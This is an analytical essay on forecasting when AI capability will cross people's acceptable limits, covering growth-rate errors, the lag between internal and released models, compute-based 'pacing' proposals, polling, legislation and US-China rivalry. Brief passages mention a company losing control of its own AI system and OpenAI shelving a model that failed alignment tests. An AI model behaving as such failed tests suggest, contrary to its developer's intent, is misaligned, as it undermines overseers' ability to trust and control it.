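An error in the growth rate shifts the dates of later milestones more than those of earlier ones. *AI 2027* depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting about a year late and ending about a year and a half late. In August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts, Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

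The shape of the curve hardly affects the crossing date when the limit is near, but it can determine the date when the limit is distant. Every case in the table starts from 14 points a year, and the rates of change are invented.

| Pace of progress | Limit 20 points away | Limit 60 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a third each year | 14 months | 34 months |
| Stays constant | 17 months | 51 months |
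| Falls by a quarter each year | 22 months | Never |

In the last row, the frontier would gain only about 49 points in total, no matter how much time passed. The published analyses show large effects too. When Kokotajlo dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder shifted later by five years.

Limits on inputs slow AI progress and delay the crossing. When Whitfill and colleagues simulated slower growth in computing power, AI became able to complete month-long software tasks four years later at a 50% success rate and seven years later at 80%. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. Input estimates can also be too pessimistic. By August 2026, nobody had updated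 the model's input figures since December, so the model assumed less spending on AI infrastructure than Halstead expected.

Automating AI research makes capability grow faster, which brings the crossing date forward. It has also caused some of the largest revisions to forecasts. In 2025, the AI Futures Project changed its model, mostly in how it represented automation, and its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. This shift was larger than the one produced by all the new evidence since *AI 2027*. The revisions of November 2026, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, moved dates earlier.

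The effect of further acceleration again depends on how far off the capability level is. In the November analysis by Lifland and colleagues, further automation brought a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by at most five to seven months, the gap between the dates given by the filtered simulation and by extending AI's research taste in a straight line. Acceleration could matter much more for superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can keep accelerating software progress without more chips. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown.

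### The lag between internal and released models

Because the frontier includes unreleased systems, it crosses a person's limit earlier than public models suggest. For example, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and in April Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 9 June the company announced, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a model of the same class for general use. The lag was at least three months, and outsiders don't know how long Mythos Preview had existed before METR tested it.

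A three-month release lag leaves the public 3.5 ECI points behind the frontier when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and about 7 points behind when it gains 29. Faster progress therefore widens the capability gap even if companies release models as promptly as before.

A constant lag between internal and public models shifts the crossing date by the same number of months whatever the limit, but a changing lag also distorts the measured growth rate. If the lag grows from two months to five over a year, public models show only nine months of progress in that year, and a trend line through them underestimates growth by a quarter. There are reasons to expect the lag to change. *Week of 2026-04-26* (2026), a weekly log of AI developments, described release decisions that spring as depending increasingly on cyber and biological risk and on infrastructure shortages. Lifland and colleagues now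 estimate AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models, instead of using a single number for both.

Which date to use depends on the person's concern. Someone worried about an AI company losing control of its own system needs the internal date, while someone worried about strangers using AI to commit fraud needs the release date, which may be months later.

### The size of a deliberate slowdown

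Most published forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but in 2026 the idea of slowing it gained support among people who build AI. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a specified capability level, which means setting a crossing date by policy. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast".

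*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains one of the few estimates of how much time a limit on capability research would gain. Under the proposal, each company would limit this research to a fixed share of its computing power. It would log everything it runs on its chips and classify whether the work makes AI more capable, and an independent auditor would check the results. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year.

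The size of that estimate is plausible. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, so a 15% limit would cut this by about three-quarters. If the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for experiments, as Cotra assumes, the limit would reduce it to √(15/64), or about 48%, of its previous level. This result holds only if companies cannot disguise capability research as something else, and Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the classification has many edge cases.

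The table compares a year's delay with the other shifts.

| Driver | Effect on the date | Size | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in computation | Later | 4 to 7 years | Month-long software tasks |
| Whether doublings of the time horizon get easier | Either | 5 years | Automated Coder |
| How a model represents automation | Either | 3 to 5 years | Full automation of coding |
| Where the limit lies | Either | Over 3 years | Automated Coder |
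| Progress at 65% of the expected pace | Later | 1 to 1½ years | Automated coding to superintelligence |
| A 15% limit on capability research | Later | 1 year | Intelligence explosion |
| Lag before release | Earlier than public models suggest | At least 3 months | Mythos-class models |

The order is rough because the shifts apply to different milestones, and most of the largest come from analyses made when those milestones looked several years away. Errors shrink in proportion to the remaining distance to a milestone, so the same disagreements would now shift the date by fewer months. By contrast, a year's slowdown would be a large change for someone whose limit is 17 months away.

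The table also understates the uncertainty about the public's limits. Its figure of over three years comes from forecasters who had already agreed on a milestone and were unsure only how long a task an AI must be able to complete to reach it. When the limit is a phrase from a poll, uncertainty about what it means probably belongs at the top of the table, because reasonable readings range from systems that already exist to ones more capable than the best human experts.

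### When unease delays the crossing

A slowdown may depend on what people accept. If AI passes the limits of enough people, they may press companies or governments for restrictions, which would reduce g and delay the crossing for everyone with a higher limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects something like this to happen because the speed of progress will eventually alarm policymakers. Leicht also warns that nobody has yet settled what pacing would mean in practice, so governments may adopt a flawed version.

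People do want AI to be safe, at least when they have to choose between policies. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their goal, in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals meant to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than ones meant to promote innovation, which was about four times the effect of either of the other two features.

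The experiment also shows how weakly policy can reflect public opinion. The preference for safety was strong in the US, yet Lundgren and Tallberg judged the US approach the least consistent with what the public wants. Respondents with high incomes, education and professional jobs, who tend to have more political influence, cared less about safety relative to innovation. "Safety" in the experiment meant protecting people from AI's harms, which a government could attempt without limiting AI's capability.

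OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of unacceptable behaviour leading to a restriction. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Its safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model already existed, so shelving it delayed a release but did not lower the highest level of capability reached. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was also applying its own standards, so the case is weak evidence that public unease can slow capability growth.

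Legislation could affect capability more directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it at the start of 2027 and this power were among the delayed measures, the government could not use it until mid-2028. By then the frontier would have gained 21 ECI points at the long-run trend, or about 28 at the pace of the past year or so. The law would come too late for anyone if the most capability they accept is closer to today's frontier than that.

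Forecasts can trigger a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues' November update predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, on that basis, called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments believe the forecast and follow the advice, the Superhuman AI Researcher will not arrive in 2027.

An invented example shows how to allow for this. Suppose a crossing by a certain date has a 60% chance if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance after a slowdown. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is 0.8 times whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing 60% makes a slowdown 48% likely, which lowers the true chance to 36%. But publishing 36% causes less alarm, and the true chance becomes 46%. The only forecast that remains correct after people react to it is the solution of

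p = 0.6 − (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.8p

which is about 43%. Forecasters don't know how strongly governments react to forecasts, which is a good reason to publish conditional ones. It also means that nobody should mark a conditional forecast as wrong merely because a slowdown occurred.

### Competition and national rivalry

The same forecast could also make companies and governments hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' money. He notes Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors.

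A pause by one company alone would also achieve little. The most capable system anywhere sets the frontier, so the pause would delay the frontier by no more than the company's lead over its closest competitor. In November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models had roughly equal ECI scores, so on that measure neither company could have delayed the frontier much by stopping alone.

A slowdown in one country would delay the frontier only until another country caught up. Lifland and colleagues put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about four months on the ECI, though they suspect the true gap is larger. If China's progress were unaffected, a one-year American slowdown would delay the frontier by about four months, after which Chinese developers would lead. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason. Anthropic has also argued that a good outcome depends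 partly on where developers build the most capable systems first.

Rivalry with China may be a weaker obstacle to a slowdown than this suggests. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the US has about nine times China's computing power for AI, which increasingly translates into more AI researchers and more experiments. The advantage would last through a slowdown unless export controls failed or China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

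American voters also seem less concerned about the rivalry than their president is. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half thought the same about competing with China.

A long slowdown would probably still need an international agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He favours pausing immediately, negotiating with China, and resuming development if the negotiations fail. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Public support for an agreement is also weakest in China and the United States,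 where it matters most. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

Some restrictions would not delay the crossing in the long run. The think tank IFP suggests that reducing risks may be necessary to sustain rapid AI progress. Modest rules that prevented a disaster could also prevent the much harsher rules that might follow it. The frontier might then reach a distant limit sooner than it would have without the modest rules.

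Uncertainty about whether there will be an international agreement would split the possible crossing dates into two separate groups. For example, a limit might have a 70% chance of being crossed in 2028, without an agreement, and a 30% chance of being crossed in 2038, with one. The average date is 2031, but the limit would not be crossed that year in either case. The median is 2028, which leaves out the chance that the crossing comes ten years later. A forecaster would do better to give both dates and the probability of an agreement.
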